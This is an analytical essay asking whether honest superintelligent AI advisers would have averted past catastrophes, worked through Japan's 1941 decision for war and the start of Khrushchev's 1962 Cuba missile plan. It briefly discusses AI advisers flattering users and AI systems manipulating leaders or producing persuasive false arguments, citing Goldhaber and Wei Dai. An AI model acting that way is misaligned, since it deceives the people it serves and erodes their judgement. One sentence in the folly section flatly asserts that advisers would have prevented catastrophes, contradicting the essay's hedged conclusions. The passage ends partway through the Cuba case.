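# Would superintelligent advisers have prevented past self-inflicted catastrophes and near-misses?

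## The question and how history can test it

A self-inflicted catastrophe is a disaster that results from a choice made by the people who suffer it or are accountable for it, when they had an alternative. A near-miss is an episode that could have ended in catastrophe but did not. Most of these episodes involve both ignorance and ambition or fear. The people in charge did not know some important facts and went ahead despite knowing others. Historians argue about how much each contributed.

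Writers on advanced artificial intelligence have given that argument practical importance by asking whether self-inflicted catastrophes would stop if a leader's adviser were superintelligent, honest and loyal. The answer affects what AI developers should aim for. Many of them want to build AI that is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not that is wise. The principal is the person or body that an adviser serves and that makes the decision. Intent-aligned AI would prevent a large share of self-inflicted disasters if ignorance causes most of them, but far fewer if leaders mostly know what they are risking.

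Seven decisions can serve as a test: Japan's choice of war with the United States in 1941, Nikita Khrushchev's dispatch of nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, John F. Kennedy's response to them, the handling of the nuclear alarms of autumn 1983, the safety test that destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in 1986, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the war with Iran in 2026. They are a biased sample because they are famous for going wrong or nearly doing so, but they are well documented and the stakes were very high.

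### What the adviser can and cannot do

The imagined superintelligent adviser is honest, reasons and forecasts far better than any human, and can only give advice. It comes in a weaker and a stronger version.

The file-bound adviser has only the evidence that its own side held at the time. It has read every cable, intelligence report and engineering manual in the government's possession, including those that sat unread in another ministry, and it can notice that a shipping estimate in one paper contradicts a fuel estimate in another. The investigating adviser can also direct the gathering of any evidence obtainable at the time. It can ask for a reconnaissance flight, a laboratory test, an interview with the engineer who designed the part, or a direct inquiry to a foreign government. It cannot use instruments not yet invented or findings that would have arrived after the deadline.

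Neither version of the adviser can make decisions or force the principal to follow its advice. If the principal hears the forecast and gives the order anyway, the adviser cannot veto or delay it. Neither version can read minds, so it can only infer an opponent's intentions, and an opponent who has not yet made up his mind has no settled intention to infer.

Honesty and loyalty also limit what an adviser can prevent. An honest adviser may not exaggerate a danger to frighten a reckless principal into caution, and a loyal one keeps helping after it has given its warning. If the principal has decided to go to war, an intent-aligned adviser will tell him the odds and, if he persists, help him plan the war.

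### Two expectations of AI advice

Ben Goldhaber states the hopeful position clearly in his essay *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. The essay is about the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, which design still more capable ones. Goldhaber opposes an uncontrolled explosion but accepts that reasonable people disagree about how real the danger is. He supposes that people turn to AI advisers they trust, and that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true. He also supposes that the methods are shared, so that different advisers and their users can rely on one another's reasoning. Under these conditions, he argues, the advisers would counsel against an intelligence explosion if and only if it really was dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around their advice.

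He sketches two ways this might happen. In the first, everybody has such an adviser. The advisers point out that most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion, and each adviser can also work out that the others are reaching the same conclusion. The worry becomes common knowledge ("we all know that we all know"), and a supermajority forms that is strong enough to halt the race. In the second, the advisers counsel governments. Rival states have reasons to sabotage each other's AI projects before anyone gains a decisive lead, much as nuclear rivals once had reasons to fear a first strike, and a stable balance requires every state to understand these incentives. Good advice to all of them makes a blunder from misunderstanding less likely, and the advisers can also suggest hardware and institutions for verifying an agreement. *Design sketches*, from the research organisation Forethought,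 makes a related case for AI tools that improve "strategic awareness". It argues that humanity is moving toward advanced AI with little grasp of its trajectory or its options, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

Goldhaber lists six doubts about his own proposal. Advisers might flatter their users and entrench what they already believe. People might be unable to check whether the advice is wise. The companies that build the systems have an incentive to play down catastrophic risk, and their systems could pick up that bias. Many groups will claim to offer truthful AI, and buyers may not be able to tell which of them do. Relying on advisers could gradually lead people to lose control. Wise advisers may also take longer to build than merely clever ones.

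Four of these doubts concern how good the adviser is or how hard it is to recognise a good one. The other two are that people may depend on the adviser too much and that it may arrive too late. The list omits the decision-maker who fully understands the danger and prefers to take the risk. Goldhaber's first scenario works because the people who receive the warning are the ones who would lose. A leader deciding whether to go to war may not be among those who would lose.

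Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI safety, starts from the principal instead. In two short posts from December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he complains that AI safety researchers tend to assume that the human in the system is safe. Both posts head the reading list on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* topic page. Machine-learning systems behave well on inputs that resemble their training but can behave badly on others, and an attacker can search for inputs that make them fail. Dai sees no reason to think human values and judgement are any more reliable.

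If he is right, an AI that sincerely tries to help can still make matters worse. It could give people power so fast, or put them in situations so new, that their moral judgement cannot keep up. If asked to find what its users would most like, it might in effect search for the options they are least able to resist. At a user's request, it could also produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai adds that other people's AIs will have reasons to manipulate a leader, and that manipulating is easier than defending against it, because an attacker can check whether the target now behaves as desired, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

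One reply is that a superintelligence aligned with its user would think of all this and take care to avoid it. Another is that people already have a safeguard, because they can use slow, explicit reasoning to catch errors in their quick intuitions and use intuition to reject a monstrous chain of reasoning. Dai grants that this safeguard often works between humans but doubts that it would hold under much stronger pressure, partly because motivated thinking can bias intuition and reasoning in the same direction.

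The two men disagree less than this suggests. Dai has since written that humans are terrible at strategy and that good strategic advice from AI would help a great deal in a crisis, though he adds that it would be difficult to get the people who matter to ask for such advice and trust it. History can show how leaders behaved when somebody gave them an accurate warning and what drove them when nobody did, but it cannot settle the part of Dai's case about new powers and new temptations, since no leader in 1941 or 1962 had them.

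### The five conditions

Advice averts a catastrophe only if all of the following hold.

1. The fact can be known before the decision.
2. The fact reaches the decider.
3. The decider believes it.
4. It changes which option the decider prefers.
5. The decider controls the outcome.

Because all five conditions have to hold, moderately good odds for each give poor odds overall. If each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three.

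Superintelligence helps most with the first three conditions. An adviser that can investigate expands what a government can know. If it speaks directly to the leader, it also bypasses officials who shorten, soften or withhold bad news, though the leader must still ask, or at least listen. Getting the leader to believe the advice is harder. A long record of correct forecasts would earn the adviser credit, but a leader may still reject a forecast he cannot bear. The adviser is weak on the last condition because it can only advise. Even after making the best available decision, a leader may depend on an opponent's nerve, a submarine captain out of radio contact, or a machine that no one can stop any longer. Advice given early enough can sometimes keep him out of that position.

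Goldhaber's hope and Dai's worry conflict over the condition about preference, which a simple calculation makes precise. A leader is considering a dangerous act. He gains 10 if it goes well, loses 100 if it ends in disaster, and gains and loses nothing if he doesn't act. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected value of acting is 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. This is positive when p is below 10/110, or about 9.1%, so he acts if he thinks the risk is lower than that.

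If he believes the risk is 5% when it is really 20%, he acts, because he calculates that acting is worth 4.5 when it is actually worth −12. An honest adviser who convinces him that the risk is 20% stops him, which prevents any catastrophe that acting would have caused.

Now suppose that the leader would lose 30 by refraining, because he would lose his office. He compares 10 − 110p with −30, so he prefers to act if p is below 40/110, or 36.4%. The adviser gives him the same correct figure of 20%. He believes it and still acts, because an expected loss of 12 is better than a certain loss of 30. In general, with a gain G or a loss L from acting and a loss R from refraining, the threshold is (G + R) / (G + L), so the more the leader would lose by refraining, the greater the risk he will knowingly accept.

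If the 30 is the leader's alone and the country would lose nothing by his departure, the country's threshold is still 9.1%. Between 9.1% and 36.4%, a perfectly informed leader acts against his country's interest. His motive is beyond the reach of advice, meaning that an aim or fear makes him prefer the dangerous option even when he correctly understands its risks.

An adviser can still help inside the band. The leader may be wrong to put his loss from backing down at 30. Perhaps he would survive the climbdown, and an adviser who knows his party's politics can show him so. Or the adviser may find a less damaging way to back down. At a true risk of 20%, acting is worth −12, so any retreat that loses him less than 12 is better. A face-saving formula can therefore persuade him to back down when an accurate forecast could not. No leader does this sum, and real fears have no numbers attached, but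 the arithmetic helps to separate two questions that accounts of disasters often confuse: what the leader thought the risk was, and how much risk he was prepared to take.

### Arguing about what did not happen

Any claim that an adviser would have prevented a war is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Many historians distrust such claims. E. H. Carr called the exercise a parlour game, and Michael Oakeshott thought it a complete rejection of history. The political scientist Jack Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, takes the complaint seriously and notes that writers readily produce "counterfactuals of convenience" that support their own politics. But anyone who calls something a cause implies that things would probably have gone differently without it.

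James Fearon's *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) describes two ways to test whether one thing caused another when an experiment is impossible. A scholar can compare many actual cases, or imagine how a single case would have gone without the suspected cause. Because the imagined case has no statistical support, the scholar has to rely on general principles about how people behave and known facts about the situation, and should state both explicitly.

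Fearon's main test is cotenability, a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The imagined change must be able to coexist with everything else that the argument holds fixed. Fearon's example is the First World War. Stephen Van Evera had argued that Europe's leaders shared a "cult of the offensive", a belief that striking first brought great advantages, and that without it the crisis of July 1914 would probably have stayed within the Balkans. Scott Sagan replied that a Europe without the cult would have differed in other ways. Armies built only for defence could not have protected distant allies, and that might have caused other wars. Fearon concludes that the method suits small causes, such as a single policy decision, better than large ones such as nationalism. Records often show that leaders weighed several options, and one can sometimes imagine them choosing a different one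 without changing the rest of the world.

A second example in his article is very close to the question about advisers. Robert Jervis had written that if the leaders of 1914 had realised the fighting would last four years, "they might well have held back." Fearon points out that this claim about the effect of good information assumes that leaders respond to the costs of war. In a footnote, he notes that one could instead argue that a key actor would have ignored the new information, out of wishful thinking or the discomfort of admitting an error. Deciding which is true of a particular leader requires evidence about him, such as how he treated earlier warnings and what he told colleagues he feared.

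Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up the best-known checklist for judging counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) goes through its six criteria. First, the scholar should state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow, and vary one cause at a time. Second, the principles linking the change to its supposed result should be consistent with each other and with the change. Third, the change should disturb as few well-established facts as possible, which Tetlock and Belkin call the minimal-rewrite rule. Fourth and fifth, the linking principles should agree with established theory and with established statistical findings. Sixth, they should have implications that someone can check against other real-world evidence.

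Putting a superintelligent adviser in Tokyo in 1941 plainly breaks the minimal-rewrite rule. It is like giving Napoleon missiles, the stock example of a change too far-fetched to be worth discussing. In Levy's terms, it is a "miracle" counterfactual, whereas an assassin missing his shot would be a "plausible world" one. Levy says miracle counterfactuals are useful mainly for testing whether people's arguments are consistent, but are a poor guide to particular events.

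Most of the miracle can be removed, however, if the adviser arrives shortly before the decision and on one side only. A government that had owned such an adviser for ten years would have had different factories, different alliances and probably different enemies, so imagining that case teaches us nothing useful. With a late arrival, the change is roughly that the leader received a particular true statement on a given day, with the evidence for it. Human advisers have delivered statements of that kind, and the archives often contain one that somebody wrote and nobody passed on. The commentary from the University of Turku supports this approach with an everyday example: had there been no oatmeal in the author's kitchen one morning, he would have eaten bread. A man whose oatmeal mysteriously vanished might become paranoid, but that is irrelevant to what he would have eaten for breakfast. A leader's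 astonishment at meeting a thinking machine is irrelevant for the same reason.

Levy adds two cautions that matter for wars and crises. Predictions should be short-term, because uncertainty grows with each imagined step, and they should allow for other people's reactions, which can return events to their original course. If good advice stops a leader from going to war in November, the leader may face the same pressures and the same generals in March. The claim that advice would have changed a decision is much easier to defend than the claim that it would have prevented the war for good.

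### Folly and hindsight

In *The March of Folly* (1984), the historian Barbara Tuchman studied governments that pursued policies contrary to their own interests. Her publisher, Penguin Random House, lists Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor among her examples. She set three tests for folly. People at the time must have seen the policy as counter-productive, "not merely by hindsight" (quoted in Stabenow, *Alternative title*, 2017). A feasible alternative must have been available. And the policy must have been that of a group and have persisted beyond any one political lifetime.

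Her requirement of a feasible alternative is already part of what makes a catastrophe self-inflicted. The requirement of a long-lived group policy suits her subjects, such as the Renaissance popes and the American war in Vietnam, but it would exclude Khrushchev's missiles and a test that went wrong in one night, and we have no reason to exclude those when asking about advisers. Her requirement that people doubted the policy at the time is the useful one here. If somebody warned of the disaster beforehand and gave reasons, then an adviser could probably have learned the relevant fact.

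Superintelligent advisers would probably have prevented past self-inflicted catastrophes and near-misses. Barbara Tuchman's test for folly requires that someone at the time recognized the danger. In the University of Sydney's *The March of Folly (1984) by Barbara Tuchman*, a reviewer objects that every building and every custom had its critics, that critics are very often wrong, and that in hindsight we pick out the few whom events happened to vindicate. This is a strong objection, so a warning in the records counts for much more if the person who gave it had evidence that distinguished this danger from the many that came to nothing. Tuchman's test can also be too strict for an imagined adviser, which might have drawn a conclusion from the records that no human at the time drew.

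Once people know how something turned out, hindsight bias leads them to think that outcome was more likely all along. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed this in 1975 with President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. People who had estimated the chances of various outcomes before the trips later remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had for the outcomes they believed had happened. Levy also cites the end of the Cold War, which once seemed highly improbable and which some now regard as inevitable. He reports that working through alternative histories reduces the bias somewhat.

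The bias can lead us to overestimate or underestimate what an adviser could have done. It makes a disaster look easy to foresee, but it also makes the disaster look inevitable, as if no advice could have helped. In a near-miss, it makes the danger look smaller than it was, because nothing happened. If a forecast correctly puts the chance of disaster at 20%, the outcome will still be good four times in five, and that good outcome does not show that the forecast was wrong or that the gamble was sensible.

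Politicians have their own reasons to rely on hindsight. Hillary Clinton voted in the Senate in 2002 to authorise force against Iraq, and in 2006 she said she would not have done so "if we knew then what we know now". Perhaps so, but nobody had that later knowledge on file in 2002. The file-bound adviser may use only what its own side held before the decision. The investigating adviser may add only what a specific inquiry could have found in time with the means of the day. Evidence that came out afterwards, such as an enemy's archives or a leader's private diary, can establish what was true and show what the leader wanted, but it cannot go into the adviser's forecast.

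## Japan's decision for war with the United States, 1941

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years. Its army held the coast and most of the large cities but could not make the Chinese government surrender. The United States, which supplied most of the oil for Japan's ships and aircraft, wanted Japan to leave China. On 1 December ministers and military chiefs met before Emperor Hirohito and chose war. The University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference, December 1, 1941* records in two sentences that talks with America had failed and that Japan would fight America, Britain and the Netherlands. Six days later the navy attacked Pearl Harbor. The war killed about three million Japanese and ended with Japan forced out of China and occupied by the Americans.

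Ignorance explains less of Japan's decision than one might expect. Eri Hotta, in *Japan 1941* (2013), argues that the leaders largely understood they were almost certain to lose. Atsushi Moriyama, in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, likewise objects to the stereotype of the Japanese as "information illiterate". If they are right, the case weakens the argument that better advisers would have prevented the war, because human advisers had already warned the leaders. However, those warnings were less clear than people often assume.

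### What the forecasters found

The best-known forecast came from the Total War Research Institute, a government school for promising young officials, officers and company employees. In the summer of 1941, about three dozen students formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war, while the institute's staff gave them events to respond to and spoke for the high command. According to Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog post that gives the popular version of the story, the institute concluded in late August that Japan would lose any war with the United States.

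The students' reports survive in translation as *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1*, which refers to countries by letter (N for Japan, A for America, D for the Soviet Union and E for the Netherlands East Indies). In just over two weeks of August, the players simulated events from that month to the autumn of 1942. In the game, Japan invades the East Indies in mid-November 1941. The war minister then wants to strike America at once. A divided cabinet sides with the prime minister, who urges caution, but the high command gets its way at a joint conference. In January an air raid burns down 32,000 houses in Tokyo. The players cut the rice ration and run short of coal and labour. By July 1942 they are arguing over whether to also attack the Soviet Union, which has lent America bases, and several of them doubt that Japan can produce the munitions.

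The students who played the foreign, war, finance and commerce ministers and the head of the Planning Board described a war that kept spreading and that Japan could not finish. Anyone who read their reports could have concluded that Japan would lose, although the students never wrote this and even had the navy win a great battle.

The students may have been blunter in person. Naoki Inose, whose 1983 book made the exercise famous, interviewed surviving participants. In his account, the students told the real cabinet that Japan would lose, and Hideki Tojo, then army minister, replied that this was only a desk exercise and that nobody had expected to beat Russia in 1904 either. The reply sounds like Tojo, but the participants were recalling it after the defeat had proved them right.

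The army had also commissioned a more expert forecast. After Soviet forces defeated the army at Nomonhan in 1939, Colonel Hideo Iwakuro ordered Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Akimaru to set up a unit to study economic war with Britain and America, as Kuniaki Makino describes in *The Conclusions of the Army Akimaru Unit's Economic Research*. Akimaru recruited economists of every school. The central figure was Hiromi Arisawa, who was on leave from Tokyo Imperial University because the police had arrested him in a round-up of leftists. Arisawa said after the war that the army had burned the unit's report because it was unwelcome, and historians believed him for decades.

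Makino's *Survey of the Combined Economic War Potential of Britain and America* (2019) shows that it was wrong to believe the economists' report had been burned. Army publications of 1942 refer to the report as already in circulation, and Makino bought the missing second volume from a second-hand bookseller in 2014. Its contents gave nobody much reason to burn it. The economists judged that Britain could not sustain a large war alone, but that Britain and America together could fight one and still have £1.4 billion worth of munitions to spare for other countries. America would need a year to eighteen months to reach full output. The economists also looked for a weak point and found one in the shipping between the two countries. If Germany and Italy sank more than 500,000 tons a month, American help could no longer save Britain. The summary recommended stretching Britain further by attacking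 its colonies. A companion report on Germany warned that a long war with the Soviet Union would exhaust it, while a quick victory would make it stronger.

An officer could read the reports as proof that war was hopeless or as a plan for winning it. Makino concludes that readers could interpret them however they liked. Takekatsu Endo, one of Akimaru's superiors, recalled that the scholars gave in to the army's mood and added that even such a strong economy might be broken.

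The hopeful part was also mistaken. The figure of 500,000 tons was based on an estimate that Britain and America together could build about 6 million tons of shipping in 1943. The economists got that estimate by adding up each country's best year just after the First World War. American yards had since begun welding hulls and assembling them from prefabricated sections, and in 1943 they alone built 12.5 million tons. A file-bound adviser would have noticed the problem, since it would have read in the second volume that a country with America's steel and machinery can expand its yards fairly easily. An investigating adviser could have sent someone to look at the yards.

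### From Indochina to Pearl Harbor

In late July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, a French colony with airfields within reach of British Malaya and the oil of the East Indies. America froze Japan's assets and by early August had cut off its oil. This surprised many of the officers who had planned the move. The army general staff's war diary had recorded the conviction that there would be no embargo if Japan stopped at Indochina. American leaders misjudged Japan too. *The Conflict of Realism and Liberalism* (Saito, 2014) quotes Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, who did not believe that the Japanese would go so far as to fight the United States.

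On 29 July 1941, the Emperor heard how poor Japan's odds were. Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, had come to argue for war, and the Emperor asked him about a long war. Saito cites a senior naval officer's notes, which record that Nagano admitted he could not calculate a victory, although the papers predicted one. The Emperor wondered how anybody could start a war without a prospect of winning it.

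The embargo nevertheless strengthened the case for war. *The Pacific War*, a chapter of a Waseda University dissertation, traces how Japan's leaders came to see the country's decline as certain and war as the only way to stop it. On 6 September an Imperial Conference set an October deadline for diplomacy. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe wanted to meet President Roosevelt, and he let the American ambassador know that he would drop the army's hardest terms once he and Roosevelt were alone. American officials wanted an agreement first, and the meeting never took place.

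On 12 October Konoe called his chief ministers to his house. The Japanese archive JACAR states in its chronology that the navy opposed withdrawing from China. This is hard to reconcile with Tojo's statement to the cabinet two days later, on the army's behalf, that withdrawal was the heart of the matter and he could not give way. The navy had a different fear. It was burning 400 tons of oil an hour and growing weaker every month, yet for years it had received a vast budget to prepare for war with America. An army general indicated that if the navy said openly that it could not fight, the army would restrain its own hotheads. The navy minister refused to say so and left the choice to Konoe, who resigned on 16 October.

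Koichi Kido, the Emperor's closest adviser, had suggested in August that Japan endure hardship and rebuild instead of fighting, an idea that Saito examines in *Introduction to a Political-Economic Analysis of the Outbreak of War* (2015). But Kido now proposed Tojo as prime minister. According to Sugaya's *Hideki Tojo and Soho Tokutomi during the Greater East Asia War* (2021), he did so because he wanted a responsible government to settle the policy and wanted to keep the blame away from the throne. At the Emperor's wish, Tojo reopened the whole question of whether to go to war.

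*Japan's Decision for War* (Nobutaka Ike, 1967) translates the detailed records of 62 conferences from 1941. Of these, 57 were Liaison Conferences, at which the government and the high command bargained every few days. On 1 November they argued past midnight over whether to avoid war and endure, fight at once, or prepare for war while negotiating. Okinori Kaya, the finance minister, asked whether the American fleet would attack if Japan simply waited. Osami Nagano, the navy chief of staff, didn't know. Kaya thought it would not. When the civilians asked Nagano when Japan could fight and win, he said that the time was now and the chance would not return. They decided to prepare for war while negotiating, with a new deadline at the end of the month.

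Four days later Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the Planning Board, gave the Emperor the oil figures. Japan had 8.4 million kilolitres in store and would keep 1.5 million in reserve. It would use 5.2 million in the first year of war and gain 0.85 million from captured wells and other sources, leaving 2.55 million. By the end of the second year 0.15 million would remain, eleven days' supply at the planned rate of use, and after that captured oil would raise the balance again. The forecast also depended on the enemy sinking at most a million tons of Japanese shipping a year. Losses were about that in 1942, but they nearly doubled in 1943 and doubled again in 1944. According to History News Network's *Papers that pushed for Pacific War revisited*, Suzuki kept the 16-page typescript he read out at one of these conferences in a safe, which his relatives had opened long after his death.

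Many of the leaders who approved the war doubted it. *Japan 1941*, a HistoryNet review, highlights Hotta's account of how they kept signing vague compromises that each made war a little harder to avoid, while fanatical junior officers fed them rosy projections. Jeff Kingston's *A High-Stakes Gamble* stresses her point that the system let everyone avoid feeling responsible. Because no single leader was in charge, it is also unclear whom a superintelligent adviser would have served. Konoe already wanted peace, but the army could block any settlement, so the adviser would have had to persuade the army.

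### Why a bleak forecast could favour war

In his 2018 book on the Akimaru unit, Makino argues that accurate pessimism may have encouraged the gamble. Anybody could read in the magazines that America was stronger, but the forecasts also let the leaders compare peace with war. If Japan kept the peace without oil, it would be at America's mercy within two or three years. If it fought, it would very probably lose, but Germany might beat the Soviet Union quickly, Britain might then give in, and America might lose heart. War therefore seemed to offer a small chance of escaping the decline that looked certain under peace. Kentaro Tsuneki (2019), introducing the special issue *Risk Choice and Democracy*, emphasizes the other half of the argument, that a leadership with nobody clearly in charge is more likely to choose a risky option.

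The leaders talked this way themselves. Nagano compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without surgery but might be saved by a very dangerous operation. Tojo told Konoe that a man must sometimes jump from the high terrace of Kiyomizu, a hillside temple in Kyoto.

Makino borrows from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risks. Tomonori Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, applies it to the Japanese army and explains it with one of Kahneman's examples. Most people prefer a certain $900 to a 90% chance of winning $1,000, but would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than a certain loss of $900. People measure outcomes from a reference point, usually their current situation, and each further dollar lost hurts a little less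 than the one before. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, so they overvalue a 10% chance of losing nothing.

Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on this in 1992. In their estimate, a loss of x feels like x to the power 0.88, and a probability p of losing counts as

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

Suppose a leader can accept a certain loss of 100 or take a gamble with a 90% chance of losing 120 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. The gamble costs 108 on average, so it is the worse choice. But the certain loss feels like 100^0.88, or about 58. The loss of 120 feels like about 68, and the 90% counts as only 0.77, so the gamble feels like 0.77 × 68, or about 52. He gambles. (A further parameter makes losses weigh more than gains, but it multiplies both sides here and cancels out.)

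The leader has the correct odds throughout, so an adviser who repeats them changes nothing. But he would take the certain loss if the chance of losing were a little over 95% instead of 90%, or if the loss from defeat were more than about 134 instead of 120. An adviser could therefore help even a leader who already expects to lose, by examining the small chance of escape and the true size of the disaster.

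Japan's hope of escape depended on Germany, and the army's own economists had warned that Germany would weaken if its Russian campaign dragged on. By November 1941 the campaign was in its fifth month. The hope also depended on sinking ships faster than the Allies could build them, and the economists had greatly underestimated how fast the Allies could build. An adviser who pointed out both problems could have shown the army that its chance of escape was much smaller than it looked.

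The size of the disaster is a greater difficulty for the theory. As Kobayashi points out, defeat would force Japan out of China anyway and add enormous losses, so defeat had to be much more than a third worse than withdrawal. He answers that the army did not see withdrawal as a moderate loss. Over thirty years it had come to regard the resources of Manchuria and then of north China as Japan's by necessity, and each disappointment had led it to take more. On 5 November Tojo reminded the Emperor of a million men sent to China, well over a hundred thousand dead and wounded, four years of hardship and tens of billions of yen, and said that all this had to bear fruit. Withdrawal would also have returned Japan to third rank in an order run by Britain and America.

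Kobayashi acknowledges the method's weaknesses. The theory comes from laboratory choices between stated sums, describes individuals rather than committees, and has no rule for deciding what people count as a loss. He treats the army as one decider because its officers thought alike, but the army had split over China in 1937. And if withdrawal felt like a loss of 110 to Tojo, a gamble with an average loss of 108 was the better choice by ordinary arithmetic, without any bias. Tojo would then resemble the leader in the earlier threshold example, who knows the risk and takes it anyway. An adviser would have no bias to point out, and it cannot argue a man out of caring more about the army's honour than about the country's cities.

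### A way out of China

A better adviser might also have found the leaders another option. Makino suggests that the economists could have done more good with a plan showing that Japan could still face America after waiting three years. Such a plan would have made peace look less like gradual ruin and bought time. But an honest adviser could have presented it only if the figures supported it, and without imported oil they hardly did, so Japan needed a settlement that restored its oil imports.

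The army had once come close to choosing retreat on its own. Kobayashi notes that in 1938 the general staff planned to shrink its forces in China if the war was not over by the end of 1940, so that it could face the Soviet Union. The commanders in China objected, and the staff gave in. Tojo was also still open to withdrawal in October 1941. Saito quotes him as saying that month that he could not bear to abandon China after losing 200,000 men there. He added that a war with America would kill tens of thousands more, that withdrawal therefore had to be considered, and that he could not decide.

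Prime Minister Hideki Tojo's offer of November 1941 shows how much he could concede. Japan would withdraw from most of China within two years of a peace settlement but keep garrisons in the north and on Hainan for about twenty-five years. The United States wanted all the troops out. Better drafting could not have bridged that gap, and a prime minister who gave up the garrisons would have risked violence from army officers like those who murdered several senior statesmen in the attempted coup of 1936. Hirohito said after the war that vetoing the decision to fight would also have led to a coup.

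A truce would have been easier to reach. The Tojo government's second proposal offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil and to postpone the question of China. In the same weeks, American officials drafted a three-month truce on broadly similar terms, but they dropped it on 26 November after the Chinese protested. That day Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, instead gave Japan a note calling for full withdrawal from China. Tojo took this to include Manchuria, which Japan had held for ten years and which mattered most to the army. The note left this unclear, and an investigating adviser would have told him to ask, though the fleet for Pearl Harbor was already putting to sea.

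A three-month truce would have delayed the decision until spring, when the case for war would probably have been weaker. The Soviet army counter-attacked outside Moscow on 5 December, and by January no one in Tokyo could have counted on a quick German victory. But the truce needed Roosevelt's consent, which the adviser could not provide.

Most of the five conditions therefore held in the autumn of 1941. Japan's leaders could know that they would probably lose, they heard this warning and mostly believed it, and they were free not to attack. The preference condition failed, because the warning did not make them want peace on the terms they could get. A superintelligent adviser would have improved on the human ones by showing how weak the hope of a German victory was and by pressing for a truce, and it might have delayed the war. It probably could not have persuaded the army to leave China.

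A superintelligent adviser's best opportunity came in July. The officers who sent troops into southern Indochina neither wanted nor expected an oil embargo, so a convincing forecast of one would have given them a reason to stop that fit their own aims. The adviser could only have given odds, because Roosevelt had not fully decided what the freeze on Japanese assets would cover, and his officials turned it into a complete embargo over the following weeks. But a few airfields were not worth even a 50 percent chance of losing most of the navy's oil. If the officers had believed the forecast, Japan might have avoided the choice it faced in November, at least for that year.

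## Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba, 1962

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, expected to succeed when he sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, unlike Japan's leaders, who went to war in 1941 half expecting to lose. He was confident partly because a marshal had told him that palm trees would hide the missiles. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, months after Soviet officers in Cuba had realised that the trees would hide nothing. Two weeks of acute danger followed before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. A superintelligent adviser could probably have pointed out the mistake, but Khrushchev might have gone ahead anyway, as he did when his closest colleague raised the same objection at the first meeting.

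### What Khrushchev wanted

Fidel Castro's Cuba was the Soviet Union's only ally in the Americas. In April 1961 the CIA landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, where Castro's army defeated them, and Khrushchev came to see the landing as a rehearsal for a real invasion. A report by his son-in-law strengthened this fear. *Alexei Adzhubei's Account of His Visit to Washington* (Adzhubei, 1962) reported to the party leadership that President Kennedy had compared the Cuban revolution with the Hungarian one of 1956, which Soviet troops had crushed. During a visit to Bulgaria in mid-May 1962, Khrushchev decided to send the missiles.

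The National Security Archive (2012), introducing the papers of Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan, gives three motives: Khrushchev expected an invasion of Cuba, felt humiliated by the American missiles in Turkey, and worried about the huge American lead in nuclear weapons that could reach their targets. Historians disagree about which mattered most. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, follows John Lewis Gaddis in putting Cuba first and the missile balance second. Air and Space Forces Magazine calls the imbalance the most serious of Khrushchev's problems. In Serhii Plokhy's account, as Pagliarini (2021) reports it, Cuba looked like a quick remedy because very few Soviet missiles could reach the United States from home, but shorter-range ones could from Cuba. Radchenko and Zubok, in *Blundering on the brink* (2023), stress resentment and the fear of humiliation. They also think Khrushchev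 feared that China would use the loss of Cuba to challenge his leadership of world communism.

Khrushchev told his colleagues on 22 October that the whole operation was meant to deter an attack on Cuba. But he was about to have to justify it to the world, and defending a small ally was the most respectable justification available. The forces he planned to send suggest a larger purpose. The May plan provided for 60 missiles, 24 of them R-14s that could reach most of the United States, and about 44,000 troops. The troops alone would have given Kennedy a strong reason not to invade, because an invasion would have meant killing many Soviet soldiers.

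The ranking of Khrushchev's aims matters because an adviser could have suggested alternatives to missiles for some of them but not all. A public treaty and a Soviet garrison might have protected Cuba, and might also have saved Khrushchev's standing. Only missiles would have narrowed the nuclear gap in 1962.

### The palm trees

Khrushchev put the idea to the leadership on 21 May. The brief notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) include the plan: "Carry this out secretly. Then declare it." According to HistoryNet's review of Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, Mikoyan objected at once that Cuba's thin palms could not hide the launchers, so the Americans would see them, bomb them and probably kill Soviet soldiers.

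Khrushchev told Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, and Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who had taken command of the missile forces a month earlier, to make calculations and inspect the ground. But the leadership approved the plan on 24 May without waiting for the result. *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum* (Ivanov, 1962), by the general staff's operations chief, records that it did so "entirely and unanimously". The only condition in the notes was that Castro should agree. Khrushchev also had fifteen other senior men sign the proposal so that nobody could disown it later.

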